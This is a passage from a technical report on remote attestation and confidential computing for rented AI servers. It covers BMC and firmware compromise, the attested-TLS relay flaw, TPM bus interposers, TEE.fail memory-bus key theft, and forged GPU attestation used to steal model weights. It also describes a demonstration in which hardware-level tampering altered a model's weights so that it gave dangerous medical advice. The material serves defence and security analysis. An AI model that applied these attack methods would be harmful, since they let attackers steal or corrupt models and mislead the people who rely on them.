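A policy can treat missing evidence as a failed check, but forwarded evidence is harder to deal with. Suppose the operator's server A is compromised and its server B is honest. When the company enrols A, the host passes every message to B. B's TPM completes credential activation correctly, because the attestation key and the endorsement key are in the same chip. The company then records B's key as A's, so B's later quotes pass as A's while A runs the workload.

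An intruder who arrives after enrolment can't do this as easily, because the company would notice that the key had changed. A platform certificate that names A's TPM would also expose the substitution, if the company checks it. The most useful defence is to encrypt released secrets for the attested machine, as described earlier, because A would then receive a message that only B can open.

### When the boot was already dishonest

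An up-to-date policy can refuse validly signed firmware with a known flaw, but it can't screen for a flaw that nobody has reported. If the toy server's approved firmware, 12, has such a flaw, an attacker who takes control of the firmware early in the boot can bring the register to 970. Replaced firmware could do the same in the earlier example, but here the attacker doesn't need to alter the firmware file. The company can respond only after somebody discovers the flaw, by removing 12 from its reference values and treating earlier passes as doubtful.

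An attacker can also get in through the server's management controller (BMC). Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) explains that the controller can attach virtual disks and open a remote console, beneath the software that security tools monitor. NVIDIA, whose DGX H100 servers rely on such controllers, warns that an intruder in one can persist in ways that are difficult or impossible to detect.

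The security company Lava found 36,872 controllers on the public internet, and 24,650 of them gave out material derived from a password before login. Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* reports a separate scan by HD Moore of the security company runZero, which found about 51,000. At the DEF CON conference in August 2026, Moore presented 123 confirmed vulnerabilities across eight vendors. Several let an attacker run code on the host itself without a password. Counting Moore's new findings raised the share of controllers on internal networks that an attacker could enter without cracking a password from about 12% to about a third.

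These counts cover all kinds of servers, so they don't give the rate for AI servers. But Supermicro made most of the controllers in Lava's data, and GPU operators commonly use Supermicro machines.

Signature checks on updates don't always keep malicious firmware off a controller. PurePC's *Hakerzy mogą zainfekować płyty główne serwerów Supermicro nieusuwalnymi wirusami* reports on two flaws that the firmware-security company Binarly found in Supermicro's controllers. An attacker who could submit an update could alter the firmware image without failing the signature check, and the altered firmware would survive a complete wipe of the server's disks. One of the flaws bypassed Supermicro's patch for an earlier flaw. Supermicro has fixed both, but Binarly, which sells tools for finding such flaws, doubts that the fixes block every attack of this kind. It later announced two more Supermicro flaws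 with a similar effect.

The boot record can reveal some of what a hostile controller does. If the controller replaces the host's firmware, PCR 0 should change, provided that something the controller can't alter makes the first measurement. If it starts another operating system from a virtual disk, PCR 4 should change. But neither register changes if the controller waits until the boot is over to use the remote console. The company therefore also needs signed evidence from the controller, like that provided by the security chips in NVIDIA's rack switch trays, and the operator needs to keep the management network separate from other traffic.

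### The Eclypsium demonstration

In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium showed that a compromise beneath the operating system can change a model's answers. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, which carries a CNN report, describes two tests on an NVIDIA platform. In one, the researchers remotely altered the model's weights, which greatly raised the probability it gave for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the other, a model on tampered hardware told a user with chest pain to stay at home.

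The attacker generally needs network access to a management controller or to a data processing unit, a network card with its own processor. Certain security settings also have to be off. From the data processing unit, an attacker can read and change code and data in the server's memory, which Eclypsium says takes less than a minute. NVIDIA told CNN that the scenarios contained nothing the industry didn't already know, and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Two independent hardware experts who reviewed the findings for CNN found them credible, and one said the method was fundamentally the same as other direct memory access attacks.

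Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the result. It advertises continuous monitoring for AI data centres and announced that it had joined NVIDIA's programme for start-ups (Eclypsium, 2025). NVIDIA was also a partner in the demonstration, according to *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) on Eclypsium's site. The experts' reviews make it reasonable to accept that the attack works, but the demonstration provides no estimate of how many production servers leave the protections off.

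Boot measurements alone would probably not detect the altered weights, because the change happens in memory after loading. But they might reveal the precondition, which is that memory protection is switched off. If an operator does this in the firmware settings or on the kernel's command line, PCR 1 or PCR 8 may record it, and a verifier that reads the log entries could refuse the server before any weights arrive.

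### Taking the host out of the trusted parts

The main defense against all these attacks is to stop relying on the host. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, describes confidential computing as an attempt to trust only the software inside the protected environment and the hardware beneath it, and not the host's boot firmware, operating system or hypervisor. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* applies this to AI servers with a design that assumes the host is hostile and runs each group of containers in its own confidential virtual machine.

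The hypervisor still creates the virtual machine, so the processor has to measure what the hypervisor puts in it. As the hypervisor loads the machine's first contents, mainly its virtual firmware, the processor's security firmware hashes them to produce the launch measurement. If the hypervisor supplied altered firmware, this measurement would not match the reference value. After launch, the hypervisor can't read the protected memory or change it unnoticed.

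The virtual firmware then measures the kernel, and the chain continues as on a physical machine. The later measurements go into a virtual TPM or, with Intel TDX, into registers that belong to the virtual machine. When the virtual machine requests evidence, the processor's trusted components sign a report containing the launch measurement, the version of the processor's security firmware, and a short field called report data, which the virtual machine can fill with any data.

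In *TLS and TEEs*, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina develop Cocos AI, a system that lets several parties run computations on their combined data inside a confidential virtual machine. On AMD processors, its attestation policy can check the launch measurement, the chip's identifier, minimum firmware versions, and flags that limit what the host may do. It also checks the virtual machine's PCR values.

Wednesday's intruder now controls the hypervisor but can't read the weights in the virtual machine's memory. The host's PCRs matter much less, because the company no longer has to trust the host to run approved software. But the limits in the table now apply inside the virtual machine. If someone exploits a bug in the guest (the operating system and programs in the virtual machine), the launch measurement will still pass verification.

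### Who vouches for a virtual TPM

A physical TPM has a manufacturer's certificate for its endorsement key. A virtual TPM is a program, and whoever runs it could read its keys or set its registers to any value. If it runs in the ordinary host software, an intruder who has compromised the host controls it, so its quotes can't be trusted.

A virtual TPM can run inside a confidential virtual machine's protected memory. AMD's processors divide the machine into privilege levels, so the virtual TPM can run at a level where neither the host nor the guest's operating system can alter it. The processor measures the virtual TPM's code at launch, and the virtual TPM puts a hash of its signing key in the report data field of the processor's signed attestation report. The verifier uses the processor maker's certificates to check the report, the report to check the virtual TPM's key, and that key to check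 the PCR values. No separate manufacturer has to certify a TPM chip, but the verifier needs a reference value for the virtual TPM's code.

In a public cloud, the provider often writes that code. Using Microsoft Azure as an example, Sardar (2025) asked who owns the secret seed of a virtual TPM's endorsement key and who signs that key. *A Cloudy View on Trust Relationships of CVMs*, a peer-reviewed study, found that major cloud providers control critical parts of the trusted software and in some cases intervene in the attestation process. It argues that this contradicts the promise to exclude the provider. The company in the example should therefore ask whether it can inspect and rebuild the virtual TPM, or at least whether the processor's report covers it.

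Attestation can fail even with a sound TPM if the signed evidence covers too little. GitLab's *User data in TPM attestation vulnerable to MITM* (2023) describes a flaw in Constellation, a system from Edgeless Systems for running clusters of confidential virtual machines. The evidence tied a connection's key to a particular TPM but not to that TPM's PCR values, so a privileged insider at the cloud provider could have added a machine they controlled to a customer's cluster. Edgeless Systems has since fixed the flaw.

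### From two kinds of evidence to one key

The GPU's report doesn't describe the software that controls the GPU, and the processor's report doesn't describe the GPU. Intel therefore calls GPU-only attestation incomplete and recommends combining the two. For the rented server, a sound sequence looks like this:

1. The confidential virtual machine starts and asks the company's key server for the key to the weights.
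2. The key server sends a nonce.
3. The virtual machine generates a key pair and places a hash of the public key and the nonce in the report data of its processor report. It also collects a signed report from each GPU and, on Hopper, from each switch.
4. The verifier appraises the processor's evidence, including the measurements of the kernel, the driver and the attestation software. It then appraises the GPUs' evidence and the connections between them.
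5. If both pass, the key server encrypts the weights' key with the virtual machine's public key.

Intel's service forwards the GPU reports to NVIDIA and embeds NVIDIA's signed result in its own token. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no token. That is the safe choice, but an outage at NVIDIA can stop a server from starting, and the nonce can expire during a long delay. Intel also offers a local GPU verifier, which removes one call to NVIDIA but still gets reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA's services.

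NVIDIA's design for confidential containers follows the same order, with a key broker in the role of the company's key server.

### What stays outside the protection

NVIDIA says that the operator can still end the work at any time or refuse to start it. Its exclusions also include network connections and storage, which applications have to secure themselves, and flaws in the applications.

The guest must also accept some input from the host, and trusting that input has caused serious flaws. Two of them affected Contrast, Edgeless Systems' software for confidential containers. According to GitLab's *Contrast BadAML injection allows arbitrary code execution* (2026), the host supplies tables that describe the virtual hardware, and the guest's kernel runs small programs contained in them, so a hostile host could run its own code inside the protected machine. GitLab's *Contrast has insecure LUKS2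 persistent storage partitions may be opened and used* (2025) describes a guest that accepted an encrypted disk volume prepared by the host and wrote secrets to it, although the attacker knew the key. The memory protection worked as designed in both cases. The defence is to treat everything from the host as untrusted, update the guest image, and withdraw the old image's reference values.

Side channels also remain a risk. Miladinovic and colleagues note that host-level attackers have sometimes extracted secrets from AMD's protected virtual machines under specific conditions. Unmitigated Risk, whose author supports the technology, says the technology's list of known vulnerabilities grows every year. When a new flaw is reported in a processor, the company should be ready to replace any key it has released to that processor.

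### Tying the evidence together

A virtual machine and a GPU can both produce valid attestation reports even if the GPU doesn't serve that virtual machine. Intel's documentation allows the GPU to be in a different server from the client that requests attestation, as long as the driver runs beside the GPU. A combined token shows only that both reports passed in the same request, and a shared nonce shows only that both are fresh.

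The CENSUS evaluation closed part of this gap by using one certificate to link the processor's evidence to the connection that carried the GPU's report. This let the client conclude that the attested virtual machine had sent the report, but software in that virtual machine could have obtained the report from a GPU elsewhere.

The remaining step depends on the measured software. The driver must confirm that the GPU that signed the report is also the one at the other end of its encrypted session, and the serving code must send weights only through that session. If the company has verified that the image does both, a hostile host gains little by connecting the driver to a genuine GPU in the next rack, because only that GPU could decrypt the weights. The company would still be wrong about where the GPU is.

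The company's connection to the virtual machine raises the same problem. Weinhold, Sardar and colleagues write in *Separate but Together* that a secure channel needs a guarantee that it ends inside the protected environment. The usual method is to put a hash of the server's public key in the report data. Using the toy function from the section on registers, suppose the virtual machine's public key is 18 and the company's nonce is 52. The report data is then 31 × 18 + 52 = 610. An attacker with a different key, 23, would need a report that contains 765, and the virtual machine won't produce one. The attacker can forward the genuine report, but it matches key 18, and only the virtual machine holds the corresponding private key.

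This works as long as the private half never leaks.

### The July 2026 finding

On 6 July 2026, SC Media UK's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* summarised a report by The Register on a weakness in attested TLS. A TLS connection begins with a handshake in which the two sides agree on secret keys and the server proves its identity. Attested TLS adds evidence about the server's software. This evidence can be sent before, during or after the handshake, and the reported weakness concerns evidence sent during it.

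In a relay attack, the client accepts evidence from one machine while its connection ends at another. *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) examines seven choices for what to put in the report data: the client's TLS nonce, a separate attestation nonce, a value derived from the opening of the handshake, the server's public key, and three combinations of these. The paper models each choice in ProVerif, a tool that searches a protocol's logic for attacks, and finds that none prevents a relay attack.

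They explain that the evidence refers to a server the client has not yet authenticated. Each side derives the key for application data only after the evidence is sent, so the evidence can't cover that key. They conclude that evidence sent during the handshake can at best be tied to an earlier key, which protects only handshake messages.

The access an attacker needs depends on what the report data contains. If it holds only a nonce, the attacker can pass the nonce to a genuine machine and return its evidence without stealing anything. If it also holds the server's public key, the attacker must first obtain the matching private key. The public vulnerability record reflects this second case. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-33697* lists Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected on both AMD and Intel processors. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) rates the severity at 7.5 out of 10 and describes the attack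 as highly complex, requiring local access, and having no complete workaround.

A private key might leak without anyone breaking the processor's memory protection. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) mention faulty code, a key supplied from outside, and poor random numbers as possible causes. For example, some AMD Zen 5 processors could return values that were not random enough while reporting success. A report can be valid and still name a key that an attacker can guess, because the processor signs the report data without checking how the virtual machine made the key. Sardar and colleagues add that the AMD fault does not show that anyone has broken a particular attested TLS product.

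The finding does not affect TPM quotes, the processors' signing keys or attestation in general. It is the latest in a series, and *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* had already reported that Intel's RA-TLS and a draft standard were vulnerable to diversion attacks, which send a connection to a machine the client did not intend. SC Media UK's summary mixes the two kinds of attack, although Sardar and colleagues treat them as separate.

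Sardar and colleagues also compare their score of 7.5 with the lower scores of several hardware flaws, and call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. Two prominent physical attacks in their table have no score, which weakens the comparison. The evidence for the flaw itself is much stronger. The paper passed peer review for the ESORICS 2026 conference, the models are public, and several vendors have accepted the result.

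### Repairs and replies

Sardar and colleagues recommend sending the evidence after the handshake, when both sides already share a secret that the evidence can cover. An attacker in the middle has two connections, one to the client and one to the virtual machine, each with its own secret. If the secret is 9 on the client's side and 2 on the virtual machine's side, the client expects report data of 31 × 9 + 52 = 331, but the virtual machine signs 31 × 2 + 52 = 114. The client sees the mismatch even if the attacker has stolen the server's private key.

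The drawback is that the connection opens before attestation finishes, so the company must not send the key to the weights until it has checked the evidence. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes TLSLatch, a system of this general kind that ties attestation to the current connection without changing applications or certificates. It was tested in a confidential virtual machine on a Hygon processor, so an operator with AMD or Intel hardware would have to test it again.

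By early September 2026, the affected projects had responded in different ways:

| Organisation | Response, according to Sardar and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Published the relay flaw in March, then two more critical flaws in its attested TLS in August |
| Confidential Computing Consortium | Declared its sample implementation vulnerable on 17 July and archived it on 22 July |
| Edgeless Systems | Published the relay flaw in Contrast on 29 July; the researchers still list the product as vulnerable |
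| Privasys | Published its flaws in September and moved two of its libraries to attestation after the handshake |
| Meta | Does not appear among the acknowledgements; the researchers list its AI system as vulnerable |

One affected draft standard was also withdrawn by its authors. The researchers' own document is an individual draft, not an agreed position of the Internet Engineering Task Force.

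Miladinovic and colleagues accept the analysis of Cocos AI. They stress that the attacker must first extract a key from protected memory, "a non-trivial feat", but also say that a system should not rely entirely on one assumption. They plan to tie the evidence more tightly to the handshake and to explore post-handshake attestation. They add that a professional audit of Meta's system missed the relay attack, which supports the case for formal analysis.

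Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, is more reassuring, but he writes for Anjuna, which sells competing confidential-computing software. He argues that the hardware is sound and that one protocol design failed. His alternative is to attest each virtual machine first, give a shared secret only to those that pass, and use that secret to set up the connection. He is right that the flaw is narrow. But the secret has to reach the attested machine, and if the sender encrypts it to a key named in the evidence, an attacker who has stolen that key can read the secret. The rental example has the same weakness in its fifth step, so the company should deliver the weights' key over a connection that the evidence covers.

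*TEE Anchor* (2026) takes another approach, proving which organisation owns the machine that produced the evidence. It assumes that a diverted connection is dangerous only if it reaches a machine open to physical attack, such as the memory-bus attack in *TEE.fail*. Proof that the machine belongs to a trustworthy organisation would then be enough. Sardar and colleagues would reject this assumption because they think keys can also leak through software. The two defences seem complementary. Evidence that covers the connection's secret protects against a stolen TLS key, and proof of ownership matters when somebody may have extracted the processor's signing key.

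## What can an attacker with physical access forge?

An attacker who opens the rented server's case can reach the wires between its chips, and two of these connections matter most for attestation. An attacker who controls the connection between the main processor and a separate TPM chip can make the TPM sign a false boot record. An attacker who can read the connection between the processor and its memory may be able to steal the key that signs the processor's own attestation evidence. Both attacks use an interposer, a device placed on a connection to read or alter the data passing over it.

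### The wires to the TPM

Earlier sections assumed that a measurement reaches the TPM as the firmware sent it. When the TPM is a separate chip, the measurement travels as a command over a serial connection on the motherboard, and an interposer, a device inserted into that connection, can drop or change it. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers*, a draft released for public review in May 2026, describes these attacks and proposes a defence. The group's earlier documents on this connection dealt only with attackers reading secrets from it.

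Suppose the malicious bootloader, 99, runs on the toy server. The firmware correctly reports 99, but the interposer replaces it with 45. The register ends at 970, the TPM signs that value, and the company sends its key to a compromised machine.

If the attacker can only add measurements, the attack fails. Suppose the interposer adds 45 but can't remove the 99 that follows. The register then passes through 12, 417 and 65 and ends at 28, which the company rejects. With a real hash function, the attacker can't return the register to the approved value, so adding measurements alone can only deny service by making a sound server fail its check.

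The draft covers six threats:

| Threat | Consequence | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised boot firmware | The processor starts from altered firmware, or from an old version with a known flaw | A root of trust inside the processor measures the firmware |
| Suppressed measurements | A malicious kernel runs while the register shows an approved one | An authenticated session reveals dropped or changed commands |
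| Injected measurements | A sound server fails its check | None needed to prevent forgery |
| Redirection to another TPM | The true bootloader measurement goes to a second TPM, while the genuine one receives a false measurement | The processor's root of trust records which TPM the firmware used |
| Redirection at a later stage | The same substitution hides a malicious kernel, after the firmware has finished with the genuine TPM | Each program passes on the TPM's identity, and the next program checks it |
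| Unexpected TPM reset | The registers return to their starting values while the host keeps running, so an attacker can write a clean history | A reset erases a checkpoint that later software can't recreate |

### A root of trust inside the processor

The proposed defence relies on a small root of trust inside the processor's package, where an interposer on the motherboard can't reach it. It measures the early firmware and derives a signing key from that measurement and a secret unique to the chip. As a toy example, suppose the key is 31 times the secret plus the measurement. If the secret is 6 and the approved firmware measures 12, the key is 31 × 6 + 12 = 198. Different firmware that measures 13 would give 199. A real derivation would produce two unrelated keys.

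The firmware then reads the TPM's public identity key and has the root of trust add it to the derivation. If that key's measurement is 20, the signing key becomes 176, the remainder when 31 × 198 + 20 = 6,158 is divided by 997. An impostor TPM with the measurement 21 would give 177. The signing key's certificate lists both the firmware and the TPM and leads back to the processor's manufacturer. A remote verifier can therefore see which firmware ran and which TPM it was communicating with.

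The processor and the TPM now open an encrypted, authenticated session using SPDM. If the firmware detects that somebody has dropped or altered a command, it ends the session and gives up access to its signing key until the next restart. The TPM can also tie a stored secret to the signing key, so that a machine with different firmware can't use the secret. For systems without SPDM, the draft describes a stopgap in which the firmware encrypts a session secret with the TPM's public key.

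With this design, the company should no longer judge the firmware by the PCRs alone. The Trusted Computing Group prefers to keep all measurements in the processor's root of trust. If some must go to the TPM, the verifier needs proof that they arrived through the protected session. One option is to record them in a part of the TPM's permanent memory that only the holder of the session's key can write to.

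The verifier still has to decide whether this processor and this TPM belong together, and the draft suggests using the platform certificate for that. The company can't assume that any server on sale works this way, because the draft is unfinished and carries a notice not to design products from it. The method also requires a processor with a suitable root of trust.

### What the guidance leaves out

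The draft excludes several attacks:

- previously unknown bugs in legitimate code
- interposers between the processors of a machine that has more than one
- interference with traffic inside the processor or the TPM
- reading secrets from the host's memory, whether through a device with direct access or by removing the memory chips while they still hold data
- theft of the root secrets inside the TPM or the processor
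- opening either chip's package
- tampering with the locality signals or with the authorisation that protects the platform's TPM settings
- denial of service

Excluding traffic between processors matters for AI servers because many have two processors. Excluding memory is more serious because the software that uses the protected session keeps its secrets there.

An attacker may not need physical access. On some machines, programmable chips sit on the connection between the processor and the TPM to handle small electrical tasks. According to the draft, an attacker who gains remote access to such a chip might be able to use it as an interposer. Operators should therefore include these chips when deciding which firmware to attest and update. The Trusted Computing Group considers it reasonable to assume that a motivated attacker will have physical access at some point in a complex supply chain.

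### Separate, firmware and on-chip TPMs

Moving the TPM into the processor removes the exposed connection. A firmware TPM runs as a program on a security processor inside the main processor, while an on-chip TPM has its own circuit there.

| Type | Exposure to an interposer | What else has to be sound |
|---|---|---|
| Separate chip | Commands cross the motherboard, and a thief can remove the chip | The TPM's own firmware and the connection |
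| Firmware TPM | No command wires outside the processor, though its saved data may be in a separate flash chip | The security processor's firmware, which also has other jobs |
| On-chip TPM | No command wires outside the package | The dedicated circuit, its firmware and its links to the rest of the chip |

A firmware TPM shares the flaws of the security processor that runs it. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that ran unauthorised code on the security processor in AMD's EPYC Milan server chips and then extracted a root secret. The attack targeted the keys for confidential virtual machines, but a firmware TPM on the same security processor would probably be exposed too.

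An on-chip TPM therefore looks like the best of the three against an interposer, if its circuit is well isolated. A separate TPM limits the damage from a flaw in the processor's firmware and may offer functions that the processor's built-in root of trust lacks. A company renting a server rarely gets to choose the type of TPM, so it should at least find out which one it has before relying on a quote.

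A confidential virtual machine with its own virtual TPM avoids the motherboard connection, but its evidence then depends on the processor's signing keys and the server's memory encryption.

### Reading encrypted memory

The processor encrypts a confidential virtual machine's data before sending it to the memory chips, on the assumption that someone who reads the encrypted data learns nothing useful. *TEE.fail*, published in October 2025 by researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm van Schaik, showed that this assumption fails on servers with DDR5, a recent generation of memory. The researchers used second-hand parts and simple tools to build an interposer to read the encrypted data for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

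The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. The server's owner has both, while a remote intruder has only control of the operating system. A news report quoted in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes an attack that takes three minutes. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum post by an employee of Ritual, a company that uses these technologies, puts the time at about 15 minutes. Either attack would fit within an ordinary maintenance visit.

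The weakness is deterministic encryption. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value, so an observer can recognise a repeated value without decrypting it. During some cryptographic calculations, the pattern of repeats depends on the secret key, and the researchers recovered an Intel key by observing a single signing operation.

| Attack | Memory | Processors | Result |
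|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap and Battering RAM | DDR4 | Third-generation Intel Xeon | Broke Intel SGX, which protects individual programs |
| TEE.fail on Intel | DDR5 | Tested on fifth-generation Xeon; Intel also lists fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 | Extracted the key that certifies attestation keys |
| TEE.fail on AMD | DDR5 | Zen 5 EPYC | Extracted signing keys from an encryption library in a confidential virtual machine |

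The Intel result is the worst for attestation. The researchers used a key stolen from a machine with Intel's highest trust status to certify their own signing keys. They could then sign reports with any measurements they liked, on any computer, without running a protected machine. According to the forum post, a report they made with nonsensical measurements still passed at the highest status.

On AMD, the researchers don't report extracting the processor's own attestation key. But a key stolen from inside the virtual machine can be enough, because it may be the server's private key for an encrypted connection. The attack on attested TLS in the previous section needs that private key when the report covers the server's public key. AMD's Zen 5 processors can hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but this doesn't stop the interposer from reading the same data from the wires.

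### Someone else's GPU report

The researchers also passed NVIDIA's attestation without extracting a GPU's key, while running work without any of NVIDIA's protections. They presented a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer as their own. This worked because only the measured software ties a GPU's report to a virtual machine, and an attacker who forges the processor's evidence can make it list software that isn't running.

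In the rental example, an attacker could forge processor evidence for the company's approved image and put their own public key in the report data. They could then forward the company's nonce to a genuine GPU elsewhere and return its report. Both signatures would be valid and the GPU's report would be accurate, but the company would wrongly conclude that the GPU was in the server. It would then encrypt the weights' key to the attacker's public key, and the attacker could copy the model or run it on ordinary GPUs.

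The researchers demonstrated this on two applications built with Phala's dstack software, one of which was an interface for a language model. In another system, they skipped attestation entirely by taking a secret key directly from protected memory, which gave them access to a key shared across the network. The company's decryption key would also be in protected memory while the virtual machine used it, and an attacker could take it the same way, so fixing Intel's attestation keys alone would not protect the weights.

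### What Intel and AMD promise

Intel and AMD both say these attacks are out of scope. Intel's security notice, also titled *TEE.fail*, says the research doesn't change the company's earlier position on physical attacks of this type. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigation. AMD took the same view in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, which is about how an attacker with access to the motherboard could read and alter protected data.

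Intel and AMD address some physical attacks. In its white paper on TDX, Intel promises some protection against attackers who capture, modify or relocate memory contents, but none against replay, in which they restore an old value. AMD sometimes fixes flaws that it considers out of scope. In December 2025, it released firmware updates for three EPYC series against an attack that required physical access and could run unauthorised code on the security processor, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. By contrast, Intel has told the TEE.fail researchers that no microcode update can change its memory encryption.

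Schneier objects that such technology is supposed to protect against attackers with physical access. Ars Technica's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* notes that chipmakers promote it for servers in remote locations, where physical access is a leading concern. The vendors' technical documents do say that physical attacks are excluded, so a careful buyer could have known. But these attacks are the main threat for a company that distrusts the owner of the server it rents.

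Neither company appears to have brought these attacks into scope in 2026. Intel's main change is a way to record who owns a machine, which helps a customer judge the physical risk but does not change the memory.

### Replies that depend on the operator

The proposed defences differ sharply in whether they still work when the attacker runs the building:

| Defence | Against an outsider | Against the facility's operator |
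|---|---|---|
| Guarded facility | Keeps the attacker away from the server | None, because the operator controls access |
| Proof of owner or site | Exposes machines outside the approved fleet | Little, because the operator controls approved machines |
| Revocation of stolen keys | Useful once somebody discovers the theft | Little, because the operator can keep the theft secret |
| Stronger memory encryption | Protects against the interposer | Also protects, unless the operator can extract keys from the processor |

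Data centre security is an obstacle to a stranger. The forum post describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric checks, constant surveillance and six layers of physical access control. According to the post, an interposer attack there would be hard to carry out unnoticed because it would involve several people. But these measures don't help if someone stole a key before the server arrived. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question on Intel's forum, Elod points out that a key could be extracted months or years before installation, for example from a second-hand processor.

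The post also covers the risk that a government secretly compels a cloud provider to cooperate. It reports that in 2023 the United States issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to disclose the demand. Secret demands for records are therefore common, but an order to attach an interposer would go much further. A compelled operator would probably have easier ways to get data, because it already controls the network and the hypervisor.

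### Proof of a known owner or site

A guarded facility helps the company only if the server is inside it. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) notes that ordinary attestation doesn't identify the operator that hosts a virtual machine, so a user can't judge the risk of physical attack. According to the forum post, Google published the firmware for its TDX virtual machines but did not sign anything that tied the processor to its data centres, so the post's author could run the same firmware in a basement and produce matching evidence.

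Intel's answer is the platform ownership endorsement, a signed statement that a particular processor platform belongs to a named owner. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026) describe the format in a July draft, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*. The verifier reports the owner's name if the platform identifier in the processor's evidence matches the one in the endorsement. A cloud provider, a fleet manager or the owner itself signs the endorsement, not Intel, so the company relying on the verifier has to decide which signers to trust.

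Bronk and colleagues include no way to revoke a single endorsement, and Intel's tool gives each one a default life of five years. When ownership changes, they recommend a factory reset, which gives the platform a new identifier. According to the forum post, a reset also helps after a key theft because forged evidence under the old identifier won't match current endorsements. But the thief can present the old endorsement with the old identifier, and the two still match. The company is protected only if it refuses the old endorsement, the endorsement expires, or somebody revokes a certificate that the forgery depends on. Short-lived endorsements therefore seem much safer than the five-year default.

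The tools are at an early stage. Benny_Intel, a moderator on Intel's forum, announced a first version that extracts platform identifiers, which is the step before signing an endorsement. According to the forum post, nobody has announced an equivalent for AMD.

Other schemes use a second source of trust. *Mind the Gap* describes data center execution assurance, which combines evidence rooted in the chip's manufacturer with evidence rooted in the data-centre operator. An alliance called Proof of Cloud sends people to confirm that particular hardware is under a provider's control. When the forum post appeared, the alliance planned cryptographic checks and continuous monitoring but had deployed neither. A visit from someone who doesn't work for the operator provides some independent evidence, but it can't reveal what the operator does to the machine afterwards. Estimating a server's location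 from network delays, which the next section covers, has the same limit.

TEE.fail suggests a stricter rule, under which users list the individual processors they know to be in secure places and send secrets only to those. That would stop the basement server, but not an operator who extracts a key from a listed processor and uses it to sign false reports.

### Revoking a stolen key

If the company learns that a key has leaked, its verifier can stop accepting evidence that depends on that key. But the evidence itself wouldn't reveal the leak, because an interposer that only reads memory changes no measurement, and a stolen key produces valid signatures. The operator could also repeat the attack after receiving a replacement key, because a new key doesn't fix the weakness in the memory encryption.

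Recovery is even harder if an attacker steals a root secret. AMD processors derive their attestation keys from a secret seed and the versions of their firmware. A firmware update normally produces a new key, so a verifier can reject evidence signed with the old one. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes an attack that extracts the seed from an EPYC Milan processor, which lets the attacker derive the key for the updated firmware too. The verifier would then have to reject all evidence from that processor. If it can't tell which processors' seeds have been extracted, it may have to reject the whole generation.

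### Encryption the operator cannot see through

A lasting defence would protect data even from an attacker who can observe and tamper with the memory connection. The encryption must produce a different result each time it encrypts the same data, which would stop the pattern-matching in TEE.fail. The processor must also detect altered data (integrity) and old, once-valid data that someone has put back (freshness). Integrity and freshness alone would not stop an attacker who only observes the connection.

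Intel's earlier SGX on personal computers had stronger protections, but only for a small area of memory. According to the researchers, Intel gave up those protections to raise the limit from 512 MB to 1 TB. For a rough sense of the difficulty, suppose the processor keeps a counter for each 64-byte block and protects the counters with a tree in which each entry covers eight below it. The tree needs 8 levels for 512 MB and 12 for 1 TB, and the processor must update it at every write, unlike dm-verity's tree for a read-only disk. Storing 16 bytes of counter and check value for each block would take another 250 GB for 1 TB of data, not counting the tree.

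Programs can protect a few secrets in the meantime. A reader's comment on Schneier's post quotes a suggestion to place a changing 64-bit counter beside every 64 bits of data before encryption, so that encrypted values don't repeat. This doubles the memory needed, which may be acceptable for a 32-byte key, but 140 GB of weights would take up 280 GB. Each program also has to implement the counter correctly.

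Another comment there points to hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices for storing keys. Such a module could keep a signing key away from the operator, but it can't hold the whole model while eight GPUs use it. Until servers have stronger memory encryption, a company that considers the operator a likely attacker would be safer running the model on hardware it physically controls.

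## What can outsiders check when they do not trust the owner?

The attestation described so far relies on keys inside the machine, which an owner with physical access may be able to extract. Many rented GPUs also offer no attestation. Other methods measure physical effects that an owner may find harder to fake, such as the time a GPU takes to read its memory, the time a signal takes to cross a network, or the current a chip draws.

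Two kinds of outsider might use such methods when they don't trust the party that runs the machine. A tenant may suspect that a rented GPU isn't the one advertised. An inspector may need to know whether an AI developer is obeying a rule, such as a ban on training new models without approval.

### Timing memory inside a GPU

Someone who rents a gaming GPU through an online marketplace can run programs on it, but usually can't get a signed report from it. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, preprint, June 2026) proposes identifying such a GPU by timing its memory.

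A GPU contains many small processors called streaming multiprocessors (SMs), and some have a longer path to a given part of memory than others. The test program runs on every SM but lets only one SM read memory at a time. It times a series of reads in which each must finish before the next can start. The times go into a table with a row for each SM and a column for each memory location. This table describes the topology inside one GPU but not the NVLink connections between GPUs, so it can't replace the topology checks described earlier.

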